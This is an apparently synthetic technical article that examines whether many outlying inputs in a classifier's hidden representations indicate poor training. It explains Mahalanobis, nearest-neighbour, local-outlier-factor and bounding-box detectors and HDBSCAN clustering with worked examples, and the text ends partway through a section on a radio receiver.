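# Outlying inputs in neural network representations and what they say about training

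## What outlying inputs are and why they might reveal poor training

An artificial neural network that sorts images into classes processes them in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A layer's activations for an image form a vector, which is the image's representation at that layer. In a network that can tell cats from ships, the representations of cat images usually lie near one another and some way from those of ship images. Outlying inputs are images whose representations lie far from every group or in the thinly populated space between groups. People who inspect networks sometimes take a large number of outlying inputs as a sign that the training went badly, but the number also depends on several things unrelated to training.

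### A classifier for handwritten digits

Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019), in *Coloring the Black Box*, trained a small network that serves as a running example here. Its inputs are images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives the network 784 input numbers. The network has twelve hidden layers of 200 units (neurons) each. Every unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The final layer produces ten scores, one per digit, and the highest score is the network's answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the training images. The trained network classified 96.57% of the test images correctly.

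The penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the scores, represents each image in this network as a point in a 200-dimensional space, and the points that belong to one digit form a class cluster. We can expect clusters because the final step is little more than a weighted sum, so the earlier layers must already have grouped the sevens together and separated them from the ones. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) adds that early layers respond to features that several classes share, and that groups matching the labels typically appear only in deeper layers. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) found the same trend with 1,000 test images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The label of an image's nearest neighbour matched the network's answer more often in deeper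 layers.

Pardo and colleagues recorded the hidden activations throughout training and saw the images of different digits separate into clusters. Their maps compress the activations of all twelve hidden layers, 2,400 numbers per image, into two dimensions, so they don't faithfully show any single layer. By the end of training, most images were inside a cluster, and the misclassified ones were mainly at the edges. One 4 that the network classified as a 2 produced weak activations and appeared between the two clusters. A 6 that it classified as a 4 activated the units typical of both digits.

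### Far away, or hard to tell apart

An outlying input is one whose representation lies far from those of a specified reference set, often the training data, or in a sparser region than they do. The prevalence of outlying inputs is the share of a given set of inputs that a given detector flags as outlying. Neither definition requires labels.

A representation is non-discriminative if the network's later layers cannot determine the input's class or meaning from it. A representation can be outlying without being non-discriminative, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse because a point isolated between two clusters is both. For example, a 7 written in very thick strokes might lie far beyond all the other 7s and still be on their side of every boundary. And if thousands of people write 4s that look like 9s, their digits will fill a dense region where the labels are thoroughly mixed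 and no point is outlying.

The simplest way to measure the second property is to subtract the network's second-highest class score from its highest. If the gap is close to zero, a small change in the scores could change the network's answer.

Another way is to check the labels of the *k* training images whose representations lie closest to the input's. Mixed labels suggest that the layer has not separated the classes there. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example with a 9 that a network classified as a 5. Its nearest neighbours were all nines at the third layer but included fives at the fourth. This 9 was also outlying. At the third layer it lay twice as far from its neighbours as a correctly classified 8 did from its own, and at the fourth it lay five times as far.

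*Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023) measured, for test images in several pretrained networks, how many of an image's three nearest training neighbours shared its class and how far away those three were on average. The correlation between the two measures was between −0.29 and −0.49. Distant images therefore tend to have fewer neighbours of their own class, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation (0.49 squared is 0.24), so a detector of distant inputs will miss many ambiguous ones.

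The remaining measure uses class means. Average the representations of all training images of class *c* to get a centre μ_c, then compare the input's distances to the centres. If the two smallest distances are nearly equal, the input sits on the fence. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) describes a 6 that the network classified correctly even though its output lay close to the centres of both 5 and 6, and nearer to that of 5. (The distances there are between final class probabilities, not hidden representations.) *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) defines a count of such disagreements for a whole data set. At layer *j*, with *N* inputs,

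Λ(j) = (1/N) × the number of inputs whose nearest class centre at layer *j* differs from the network's answer.

If Λ(j) is zero, one could discard every layer after *j*, classify by nearest centre, and get the same answers on that data set. However, Λ(j) does not count an input that is almost equidistant from two centres if the nearer one gives the same answer as the full network.

None of these measures catches every error. A badly corrupted image can land in the middle of the wrong cluster, as Pardo and colleagues acknowledge, and then it is neither outlying nor ambiguous.

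### Other things called outliers

The literature also uses "outlier" for other things. Under-trained tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model's vocabulary that rarely or never came up in training, so training hardly shaped their vectors. Outlier features are neurons or channels whose activations are much larger than those of the rest of their layer, across many inputs. These are properties of the vocabulary and of the network's internal scale, and an ordinary sentence can involve them.

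In the last sense, the outlier is a neuron whose learned concept is unlike the others'. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) searched for such neurons (they call neurons "representations") and found one in the image classifier ResNet18 that responds to watermarks in Chinese characters. The user sets in advance what share of neurons the detector flags, 1% in that case, so the number flagged doesn't show how well training went. A flagged neuron also isn't necessarily a fault. Of six flagged in a model called CLIP, five seemed to detect concepts that were merely rare.

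### What counts as poor training

Training is suboptimal if a different duration, optimiser or setting would have given a lower error on held-out data, with the same data and architecture. Training may have stopped before the clusters had properly formed. The optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) may have been a bad choice, or its learning rate (the size of each step) may have been too large or too small. Training may also have gone on so long that the network overfitted, meaning that the error on new images rose while the error on training images kept falling. To guard against overfitting, Pardo and colleagues checked the error on separate validation images after every cycle of 3,000 steps and had a rule to stop training once it had risen for five cycles in a row.

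These failures may affect the clusters differently. A network whose training stopped too early would probably form loose clusters for both training and new images. An overfitted network might pack its training images into tight clusters and show outliers only among new images. The number of outlying training images could then fall while generalisation, the network's performance on inputs not used in training, got worse.

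The condition about data and architecture matters when comparing networks' accuracies. Pardo and colleagues trained a second network, on CIFAR-10, that reached 76.2% accuracy, while *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) reports 96.0% on the same ten classes. This gap doesn't show that the older network's training was suboptimal, because the two networks differed in both architecture and data. Athreya and Rosen used a vision transformer, a more recent architecture, and it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection.

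Faults in the data are a separate problem, because a better learning rate won't add missing kinds of examples or correct wrong labels. Some inputs are also just hard. If a smudge could equally be a 4 or a 9, a representation halfway between the two clusters is about the best any network could produce.

### The hypothesis

*HOLE* is a tool for visualising how the groups in a layer form and merge as one raises the distance at which two points count as connected. It also picks out the points that stay isolated or join a group very late. Athreya and Rosen give a reason for showing these: "Prevalent outliers suggest suboptimal model training or dataset issues." They offer this as a premise for the design, and the evidence they cite next to it supports a different claim, that deployed models often fail silently on atypical inputs.

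Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. Good training groups inputs by what distinguishes them.
2. In this network, many inputs belong to no group.
3. So the training was poor.

As a deduction this needs step 1 to hold without exception, and the usual claim is only that trained networks *tend* to group inputs by class. What remains is an argument about likely causes, and its strength depends on a ratio:

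odds of poor training, given many outlying inputs = prior odds × P(many | poor) / P(many | good).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of poorly trained networks and 60% of well-trained ones have many outlying inputs. Then finding many in a network multiplies the odds that it was poorly trained by only 1.5. Outlying inputs are strong evidence of poor training only if well-trained networks rarely have many of them, so every other cause of outlying inputs weakens the evidence.

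The hypothesis is close to obvious within a single run. Pardo and colleagues' digits separated as training went on, so stopping earlier would have left more of them between groups. The evidence across networks is thinner. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) grouped images that a layer treats alike, and found more groups in ResNet50 V2 than in the less accurate ResNet50, which has the same number of weights. They speculate that the better model may have learned more, or that the difference in architecture is responsible. But more groups do not necessarily mean fewer ungrouped images, and they say their method cannot be used to evaluate a model quantitatively.

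A noise experiment by Pardo and colleagues comes closer to testing whether outlying inputs reveal poor training. They gave the digit network 200 noisy copies of one handwritten 1. As the noise grew, the copies strayed from the original image's position, and the network began to classify some of them as twos and fours. The copies strayed far less in a clone trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data) but with noise added to its training images. So a change in training can change how many inputs stray. But the experiment doesn't show that the original network was badly trained, because that network had never been given noisy digits in training, and adding noise to the training images changes the data at least as much as it changes the training.

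### Rival explanations

Athreya and Rosen state the hypothesis alongside one rival explanation, dataset issues. A rare kind of example can stay apart because the network has seen few others like it. Bäuerle and colleagues noticed that almost all ImageNet training pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show a person holding one. A tench under water might well be outlying for a network trained on those pictures, because of the data rather than the optimiser. Mislabelled examples are trickier because they may not be outlying. A 4 with the label "9" may lie among the other 4s, where a distance detector would miss it but a check of its neighbours' labels would catch it.

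Some tasks don't produce distinct clusters. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, examined a network that recovers transmitted bits from a radio signal. When they tuned their clustering program to leave out as few inputs as possible, it put nearly all of them in one big cluster. A two-dimensional map showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. A well-trained receiver might be expected to have such a band, because conventional receivers also adapt gradually to noise, without thresholds between regimes. Step 1 of the inference therefore fails for a network like this.

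The test set can be at fault, too. Tuononen and colleagues formed clusters from the receiver's training signals and then checked where new signals fell. Of those from familiar conditions, 91.8% landed inside a cluster. Of those from a simulated radio channel outside the training range, 15.6% did. The network was the same in both cases, so its training cannot explain the difference. (One could reply that a better-trained receiver would have coped with the unfamiliar channel. Perhaps, but the count alone can't settle that.)

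The detector's settings may be the most troublesome alternative explanation for a high share of outlying inputs, because changing them can change that share even when the network and inputs stay the same. When Tuononen and colleagues changed how they prepared the activations for clustering, the share of familiar signals inside a cluster dropped from 91.8% to 79.0%. They count this as an improvement because the new method also kept all but two of the unfamiliar signals out of the clusters. They also tested an image classifier, a ResNet-50 with standard published weights, and found that 73–95% of the images belonged to no cluster under the settings that Bäuerle and colleagues recommend. If outlying inputs were a reliable sign of poor training, this widely used network would have to be very poorly trained. A different rule for selecting clusters reduced the share of images outside them.

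The choice of layer also matters. In Athreya and Rosen's vision transformer, the classes merge almost at once at layer 9 but stay distinct at layer 11. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025), which splits trained layers into specialised parts, assumes rather than shows that a layer without clusters is processing general features, and leaves it unchanged. That assumption is at least as natural as reading the missing clusters as a failure of training. When Tuononen and colleagues fed the receiver's raw activations to the clustering program without any preparation, every input came out unclustered.

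## Detecting outlying inputs by distance and density

A detector reduces each representation to one number, the outlier score, and flags the input if the score is above a cut-off. Researchers designed most detectors to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to the digit classifier. Nearly all the evidence on how well these detectors work comes from that task.

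### Distance to the class means

Write φ(x) for the representation of input *x* and, as before, μ_c for the centre, or mean, of class *c*. The simplest score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

D(x) = min over *c* of ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖²

This method needs labelled training images only once, to compute the class means. After that, it measures one distance per class for each new input, which takes very little compute. Its weakness is that it treats all directions alike. If a class spreads widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, a distance from the mean that is ordinary in the wide direction may be extremely unusual in the narrow one.

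The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each step against the usual spread in its direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the version that most later work builds on. For each of the *N* training images, take the difference dᵢ between its representation and the mean of its own class. Then pool the differences from all classes into one covariance matrix:

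Σ = (1/N) × the sum over *i* of dᵢdᵢᵀ

M(x) = min over *c* of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

If Σ is diagonal, this just means dividing each squared coordinate difference by that coordinate's variance before adding them up.

The justification for using the Mahalanobis distance comes from a fact about Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds. If every class forms such a cloud, and all the clouds have the same covariance, then the probability of each class given a representation has the same form that a classifier's final layer computes. Lee and colleagues concluded that a trained classifier's representations "might" form such clouds. The form doesn't prove this, because clouds of many other shapes also lead to it. But they also found some evidence that supports it. Assigning test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance matched the network's own accuracy on three data sets. The Mahalanobis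 distance was also better than the plain distance to the class means at telling CIFAR-10 images apart from those in other data sets.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (10, 0), and both have covariance Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so their standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. If each class is Gaussian, 99% of its points lie within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9.21 from its mean, so we can use 9.21 as the cut-off.

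The point (0, 2) scores 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16 for class A and 10²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 41 for class B. The smaller score is above 9.21, so the point is outlying. Even so, if the classes are equally common, the Gaussian model gives odds of e^((41 − 16)/2), or about 270,000 to 1, in favour of class A.

The point (5, 0) scores 5²/4 = 6.25 for both classes. That is below the cut-off, so the point is not outlying, and about 4% of each class's points lie at least that far from their mean. But the two classes are equally likely, so we can't tell from the representation which one the point belongs to.

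The two properties come apart here, as they did among the handwritten digits. The detector cannot notice the ambiguity of (5, 0) because it keeps only the smaller of the two distances, and the ambiguity lies in the comparison between them. (Plain distance would have ranked the two points the other way round, since (0, 2) is 2 units from the nearest mean and (5, 0) is 5 units from it.)

Something similar seems to hold in real networks. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a "marginal" score, which does not separate the classes, and found that it detected foreign images as well as Lee and colleagues' score did. The paper concludes that the Mahalanobis score does not depend on how confident the network's classification is.

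### Distance to the nearest neighbours

If the clouds aren't Gaussian, one can skip the summary and compare the input with the training images themselves. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescaled every training representation to length 1, did the same to the new input's representation, and sorted the training images by their distance from it. The score is the distance to the *k*-th of them:

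r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖, where z(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖

This method needs no labels and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on their own network's classes, and it rejected the Gaussian shape. The method does need the stored representations, which for ImageNet means about a million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, but a good search program can search them quickly. Sun and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 36 for the Mahalanobis distance, and a random 1% of the training images worked almost as well as all of them.

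Detection can fail if *k* is too small or too large. With *k* = 1, a single stray training image is enough to make a strange input nearby look ordinary. Sun and colleagues chose *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet, where classes have about 1,000 training images. If one class had only 200, the thousandth neighbour of each of its members would have to come from another class, and the whole class might look outlying just because it is rare.

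To compare detectors, researchers often set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure what share of foreign images also pass. Sun and colleagues did this with one CIFAR-10 network and five foreign collections. On average, the neighbour distance missed 29% of the foreign images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. But the Mahalanobis distance did better on photographs of house numbers, where it missed 9% and the neighbour distance missed 28%. On photographs of places, the Mahalanobis distance missed 84% and the neighbour distance missed 48%.

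### Local outlier factor

The neighbour distance applies one yardstick everywhere, which is unfair to a class that is naturally more scattered than the rest. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Let d_k(b) be the distance from point *b* to its own *k*-th neighbour. Then

reach(a, b) = the larger of d_k(b) and ‖a − b‖

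density(a) = 1 / (the average of reach(a, b) over the *k* nearest neighbours *b* of *a*)

LOF(a) = (the average density of those neighbours) / density(a)

A value near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. Suppose the average reach is 2 for some point and 0.5 for each of its neighbours. Its density is then 0.5 and theirs is 2, so it scores 4. In a looser class, where the neighbours' average reach is also 2, the same point scores 1 and is not flagged.

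The cost is that of the neighbour search plus one stored density per training point. The method has trouble with odd inputs that come in groups. If the reference set contains more than *k* of them close together, they are one another's neighbours and all score near 1. It also did poorly in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, where it missed 40% of the foreign images and the plain *k*-th neighbour distance missed 11% on the same representations. (Local density is also the idea behind HDBSCAN, a clustering program that leaves points in sparse regions out of every cluster.)

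### Unusual combinations of active neurons

Another approach ignores geometry and looks at which neurons are active together. In many networks a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive, so each input switches on some neurons and leaves the rest off. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, computed for every pair of neurons *n* and *m*

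rate(n, m) = (training inputs that activate both *n* and *m*) / (training inputs that activate *n*)

and called a co-activation rare if its rate was below a threshold such as 5%. An input's score is the number of rare co-activations it sets off. This needs no labels, but the cost grows with the square of the number of neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons has 100 million ordered pairs.

Myllyaho and colleagues trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, and left one class out of each network's training. In a convolutional network trained without ankle boots, the median count was 85,318 for boots and 9,380 for correctly classified images of the other classes. The median for misclassified images was 13,811, only a little above that for correctly classified ones. The highest count, 739,477, came from an image that the network classified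 correctly.

The contrast nearly vanished when they left out shirts instead, probably because a shirt has much the same parts as a coat or a pullover. The medians were then about 15,500 for shirts and 11,700 for correctly classified images. In a much smaller network, no input set off more than one co-activation below the 5% threshold. Only 4.2% of the boots set off one, so the detector would have missed almost all the boots.

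Such counts are a poor guide to how well a network was trained. Two of the networks in this experiment differed only in whether the output layer had a spare unit for the missing ankle boots. Both classified about 92% of the other test images correctly, but the median count for correctly classified images was 9,380 in the network with the spare unit and 4,547 in the one without it.

### Bounding boxes

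A bounding box records the lowest and highest value that each monitored quantity took over a group of training images. An earlier monitor of this kind only checked whether a new input fell inside a box. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turned the check into a score:

1. Split each class's training images into clusters, about as many as the square root of the number of images in the class.
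2. For each cluster *b* and each monitored quantity v_j, store the minimum L_j(b) and the maximum U_j(b).
3. For a new input, count how many quantities fall outside their interval, and take the smallest count among the clusters of the class that the network predicts.

score(x) = min over *b* of the number of *j* with v_j(x) < L_j(b) or v_j(x) > U_j(b)

In convolutional networks, the quantities include the values of the penultimate layer and, for each channel of some earlier layers, its minimum, its maximum and the share of image positions where it is active. A variant adds up how far each quantity overshoots instead of counting the overshoots. The method needs labels and a clustering step, but it takes little compute. For CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the preparation took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network and less than a tenth of a second to build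 the boxes.

A box can accept outlying points in its corners. A box around class A of the worked example that extends three standard deviations in each direction runs from −6 to 6 along the first axis and from −1.5 to 1.5 along the second. It accepts the corner (−6, 1.5), although that point's squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 + 9 = 18, more than the 16 of the outlying point (0, 2). In many dimensions, almost all of a box's volume is in corners like this one. Smaller clusters leave less empty space in each box, but then a handful of images sets each minimum and maximum, and the bounds become noisy. Yahiaoui and colleagues saw a sign of this on CIFAR-100, where using more clusters made it slightly harder to detect images that resembled the training data.

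### Where to put the cut-off

All these detectors need a cut-off, and the usual way to choose one fixes in advance the share of reference inputs that will be flagged. Suppose someone computes the scores of 10,000 reference images, sorts them, and puts the cut-off just above the 9,900th. The detector then flags 100 of those images, or 1%, whether the network is superb or has random weights. It will also flag about 1% of fresh images from the same source, as long as the network treats them like the reference images. In this example, finding that 1% of the data are outlying isn't evidence about the network, because the 1% comes from the choice of percentile.

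(Bounding boxes are an extreme case. A training image that helped to set a box's limits lies inside that box, so if the network classifies it correctly it scores zero, however bad the network is otherwise.)

The worked example shows that a calibrated count of outlying points can fail to reveal how poorly a network separates the classes. In a worse network, the mean of class B might be at (4, 0), with everything else as before. The boundary between the classes would then be one standard deviation from each mean instead of 2.5, and the share of points on the wrong side would rise from 0.6% to 16%. With the cut-off at 9.21, however, the share of outlying points would still be no more than 1%. If anything, it would fall, because some points far from their own mean would now be close to the other one.

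One solution is to calibrate the threshold on one dataset and count outliers in another. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) did this for four networks and flagged 1.0–1.7% of images like the reference set but 9–33% of measured radar images. One could also calibrate on the training images and count outliers among new images from the same source. If 5% of the new images were flagged, that would be a reason to suspect overfitting.

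The alternative is to fix one cut-off for all the networks, but this only works if their scores share a scale. Plain distances don't, because doubling every activation in the penultimate layer and halving the weights of the final layer doubles every distance without changing the network's outputs. This rescaling doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, because both divide by a spread that also doubles. Unfortunately, the same division hides the differences in cluster width that one wanted to see. If all the clusters in a network became twice as wide while their means stayed the same, the typical Mahalanobis score wouldn't change.

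A fixed cut-off is more informative when the score compares the width of the clusters with the gaps between them. In the worked example, this ratio differs between the two networks: the standard deviation along the first axis is 0.2 times the distance between the means in the good network and 0.5 times in the bad one.

### Many dimensions

The two-dimensional example is misleading for layers with many units. In *d* dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a Gaussian point from its own mean averages *d*, with a standard deviation of √(2d). For a layer with 1,024 units, the average is 1,024, the standard deviation is about 45, and the 99% cut-off is about 1,132, compared with 9.21 in two dimensions. Practically all points lie in a thin shell, with none near the mean. A representation exactly at the mean would be unlike that of any training image, yet it would get the lowest possible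 outlier score, zero. This matters in practice, since Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the detector tends to miss images of a single colour, which often produce small activations.

Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. For two random points from the same Gaussian class, the squared distance has a standard deviation equal to its mean in two dimensions, but only 4.4% of its mean in 1,024. A point's nearest neighbour is then barely nearer than any other member of the class. Real representations usually vary along far fewer directions than they have units, which makes the problem milder than this calculation suggests but doesn't remove it.

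With 1,024 units, the covariance matrix has 524,800 separate entries to estimate. If there are too few training images, or if some units duplicate others, the matrix has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this is often the case and that the usual substitute is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the training data did not vary. If every training point in the worked example lay on the first axis, the pseudo-inverse would give the point (0, 2) a score of 0, even though it would be the only point off that axis.

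### Rescaling

Points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian should all lie at nearly the same distance from the origin. Müller and Hein checked this in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, and found that the distances varied far more than expected, both within and between classes. Classes also differed in spread, so one shared covariance matrix fitted none of them well.

Their remedy is to divide every representation by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. This reduced their measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. The measure stayed at 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with a different recipe. Across 44 ImageNet models, rescaling consistently improved the detection of foreign images. It matters even more for the neighbour distance, where Sun and colleagues found that omitting it raised the share of missed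 foreign images by 61 percentage points.

The drawback is that the detector can no longer use differences in length. In the worked example, the ambiguous point (5, 0) would be mapped to the same point as (10, 0), the centre of class B.

### Which layer

Most recent detectors use the penultimate layer, but Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of a CIFAR-10 network often separated foreign images better than the last one did. They therefore used a weighted sum of the Mahalanobis scores from all layers, with the weights fitted to validation samples. In one of their tests, the detector then flagged 91% of house-number photographs, up from 55%, with the cut-off again set to pass 95% of familiar images.

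That success hasn't carried over well. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates "near" foreign images, which resemble the training data but belong to other classes, from "far" ones, which look different altogether. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher outlier score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and near images as the foreign data, the Mahalanobis score that combines layers had an AUROC of 46%, worse than guessing, and the single-layer version had 59%.

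The best choice of layers for their own bounding boxes depended on whether the outlying images were near or far. On CIFAR-100, a box around the penultimate layer alone scored 83.5% on far images and 79.6% on near ones. Adding features from the last three layers of each block raised the far score to 90.0% but lowered the near score to 77.1%. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which help distinguish an unusual kind of picture but are much the same for two kinds of animal. A count of outlying inputs from an early layer therefore mostly measures how many images have unusual textures, and it may have little to do with whether the network has learned its classes.

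### Which detectors hold up

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, that Yahiaoui and colleagues report for four detectors on three networks. The relative Mahalanobis score is an input's distance to the nearest class mean minus its distance to the overall mean of the training data, and each distance uses its own covariance.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: near / far | ImageNet, ResNet-50: near / far | ImageNet, vision transformer: near / far |
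|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.2 / 82.9 | 77.0 / 86.4 | 80.1 / 92.6 |
| *k*-th neighbour | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 | 74.1 / 90.8 |
| Bounding boxes, weighted count | 80.0 / 88.7 | 78.6 / 95.1 | 82.3 / 92.0 |

The boxes do best or nearly best throughout, but the Mahalanobis rows don't include the rescaling that Müller and Hein recommend, so the table doesn't show whether boxes beat a well-prepared Mahalanobis score. The weighted version also averages the box scores of all classes, using the network's own class probabilities as weights, and Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that this can give higher scores to inputs with uncertain predictions. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the weighting raised the near score from 75.5% to 78.6%. Part of the advantage may therefore come from measuring some ambiguity along with outlyingness.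 That is sensible in an alarm system, but it makes it harder to tell whether a network has trouble with ambiguous inputs or outlying ones.

The plain Mahalanobis distance is the least dependable of the four. It performs far worse than the neighbour distance on both ResNets but better on the vision transformer. It also does not improve with the network's accuracy. Müller and Hein tested it on two vision transformers using NINCO, a set of foreign images, with the cut-off set to pass 95% of familiar images. It flagged 69% of the foreign images in the network with 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 42% in SwinV2-B, which has 87.1% accuracy. Treating a larger number of outlying inputs as a sign of worse training would have ranked these two networks correctly, but only by luck, because the detector did worse on SwinV2-B as a result of the large variation in the length of its representations.

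## Counting the inputs that fall into no cluster

Distance and density scores need a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can fix the number of outlying inputs in advance. Clustering with HDBSCAN has a similar problem. The method groups the inputs and leaves out those that belong to no cluster, but its settings can move the share left out from almost nothing to almost everything, so that share is not a direct measure of how many inputs are outlying. Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced HDBSCAN in 2013, and Bäuerle and colleagues and Tuononen and colleagues both used it.

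### How HDBSCAN forms clusters

HDBSCAN starts with each point's core distance, which is the d_k(a) of the local outlier factor (the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour). The program then replaces the ordinary distance between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

mreach(a, b) = the largest of d_k(a), d_k(b) and ‖a − b‖

This keeps a point in a sparse region far from every other point, because its distance to each of them is now at least its core distance.

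Next comes the hierarchy. Imagine linking every pair of points whose mutual reachability distance is no greater than some threshold. If the threshold is very high, all the points form one group. As it falls, links break and the group comes apart, until every point is alone. The user sets a minimum cluster size, *m*, which determines what counts as a split:

- If a cluster breaks into two parts with at least *m* points each, both parts become new clusters.
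- If only one part has *m* points, it carries on as the same cluster and the other points drop out.
- If neither part has *m* points, the cluster ends.

The result is a tree of clusters within clusters, and the program has to choose which of them to report. The leaf rule takes the clusters at the tips of the tree, which never split again. The excess-of-mass rule prefers clusters that last over a wide range of thresholds. It gives each cluster *C* a stability,

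S(C) = the sum over the points in *C* of (1/t_out − 1/t_in)

where t_in is the threshold at which *C* appeared and t_out the threshold at which the point left it. Working up from the tips, the program keeps a parent cluster if it is more stable than the best selection of clusters inside it, taken together.

A point is unclustered, or "noise", if it dropped out before any of the selected clusters appeared. Every leaf of the tree lies inside a cluster that excess of mass selects, so on the same tree the leaf rule always leaves out at least as many points as excess of mass does.

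### Ten points on a line

Take ten points at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 10, 20, 21 and 22, with *k* = 2 and *m* = 3. The point at 10 has a core distance of 4, because its second-nearest neighbour is at 6.

When the threshold falls below 10, the three points on the right separate from the other seven, and both groups are big enough to be clusters. Below 4, the point at 10 separates from the other six and no longer belongs to any cluster. Below 3, those six points split into two groups of three, and below 2 no clusters remain.

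The leaf rule selects the three groups of three, leaving one of the ten points unclustered. Under excess of mass, the cluster of seven has a stability of 6 × (1/3 − 1/10) + (1/4 − 1/10) = 1.55, while the two groups inside it have a combined stability of 6 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1. The program therefore keeps the cluster of seven, and no point is unclustered.

If *m* is raised to 4 and everything else stays the same, no break produces two parts with at least four points each, so the tree consists of a single cluster containing all the data. By default, the usual HDBSCAN program does not select that cluster and labels all ten points as noise.

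The share of unclustered points has gone from 0% or 10% to 100%, although no point has moved. The 100% figure is especially misleading because a data set can be 100% unclustered when its points form one compact cloud that never splits, and people don't usually call such points outliers.

### Neural Activation Patterns

Bäuerle and colleagues designed Neural Activation Patterns to show what a whole layer, rather than a single neuron, has learned. A pattern is a group of inputs that produce similar activations across the layer. A person looks at the group and guesses what its members have in common.

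Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. The first step is pooling, which reduces each grid to a summary so that a striped animal counts as one wherever it stands. The summary can be the grid's maximum, its minimum and maximum, its mean, or its mean and standard deviation. The maximum measures how strongly a feature appears at any one position, and the mean measures how much of it there is overall. Adding the standard deviation to the mean distinguishes one strong activation from many weak ones. Pooling is optional, and it can hide outliers, since an image with familiar features in an impossible arrangement can look ordinary.

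The second step scales each unit, because a value of 1 in one unit may matter as much to later layers as a value of 10 in another:

scaled activation = activation / (the unit's largest absolute activation over all inputs)

Scaling keeps zero at zero, so a zero still means the feature is absent. But a single extreme image sets the scale. If one image activates a unit at 10 and the rest stay between 0 and 1, scaling squeezes the rest into a tenth of the range, and the unit then has almost no influence on the clusters.

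The third step runs HDBSCAN on the scaled values. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend the leaf rule with a minimum cluster size of five.

Tuononen and colleagues point out that the original work, which compares ResNet50 V2 with ResNet50, does not analyze the unclustered inputs.

### A pretrained image classifier

Tuononen and colleagues did that analysis. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, from May 2025, which they later revised and retitled. With the recommended settings, they found that 73–95% of inputs fell into no cluster. They measured this at two late stages of the pretrained ResNet-50, using random samples of up to 12,832 ImageNet training images.

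They also tried preparing the activations in more detail, by rescaling each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then describing the distribution of its activations with ten numbers instead of one average. This did not solve the problem under the leaf rule. Switching to excess of mass reduced the number of unclustered images at every setting they tried, as did lowering the minimum cluster size to three.

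These were training images, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the high share of unclustered images. The high share also does not mean that the network could not tell the images apart. In a ResNet-50, the final linear layer receives exactly the channel averages of the last stage and classifies most images correctly from them. This only requires each class to lie on the correct side of some boundaries, while HDBSCAN requires a dense group with a sparser region around it.

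Such groups are hard to find in this sample. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 12,832 images give about 13 per class. A sample a quarter of that size would have about three per class, too few for most classes to form a cluster of five even if the network represented them perfectly. Distances also become more alike in a space with 2,048 dimensions, so a group of 13 stands out less.

### A radio receiver

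DeepRx, the radio receiver that Tuononen and colleagues examined, works well by conventional standards. Its error rate is close to that of a receiver that knows exactly how the radio channel has distorted the signal, particularly when interference and noise are strong.

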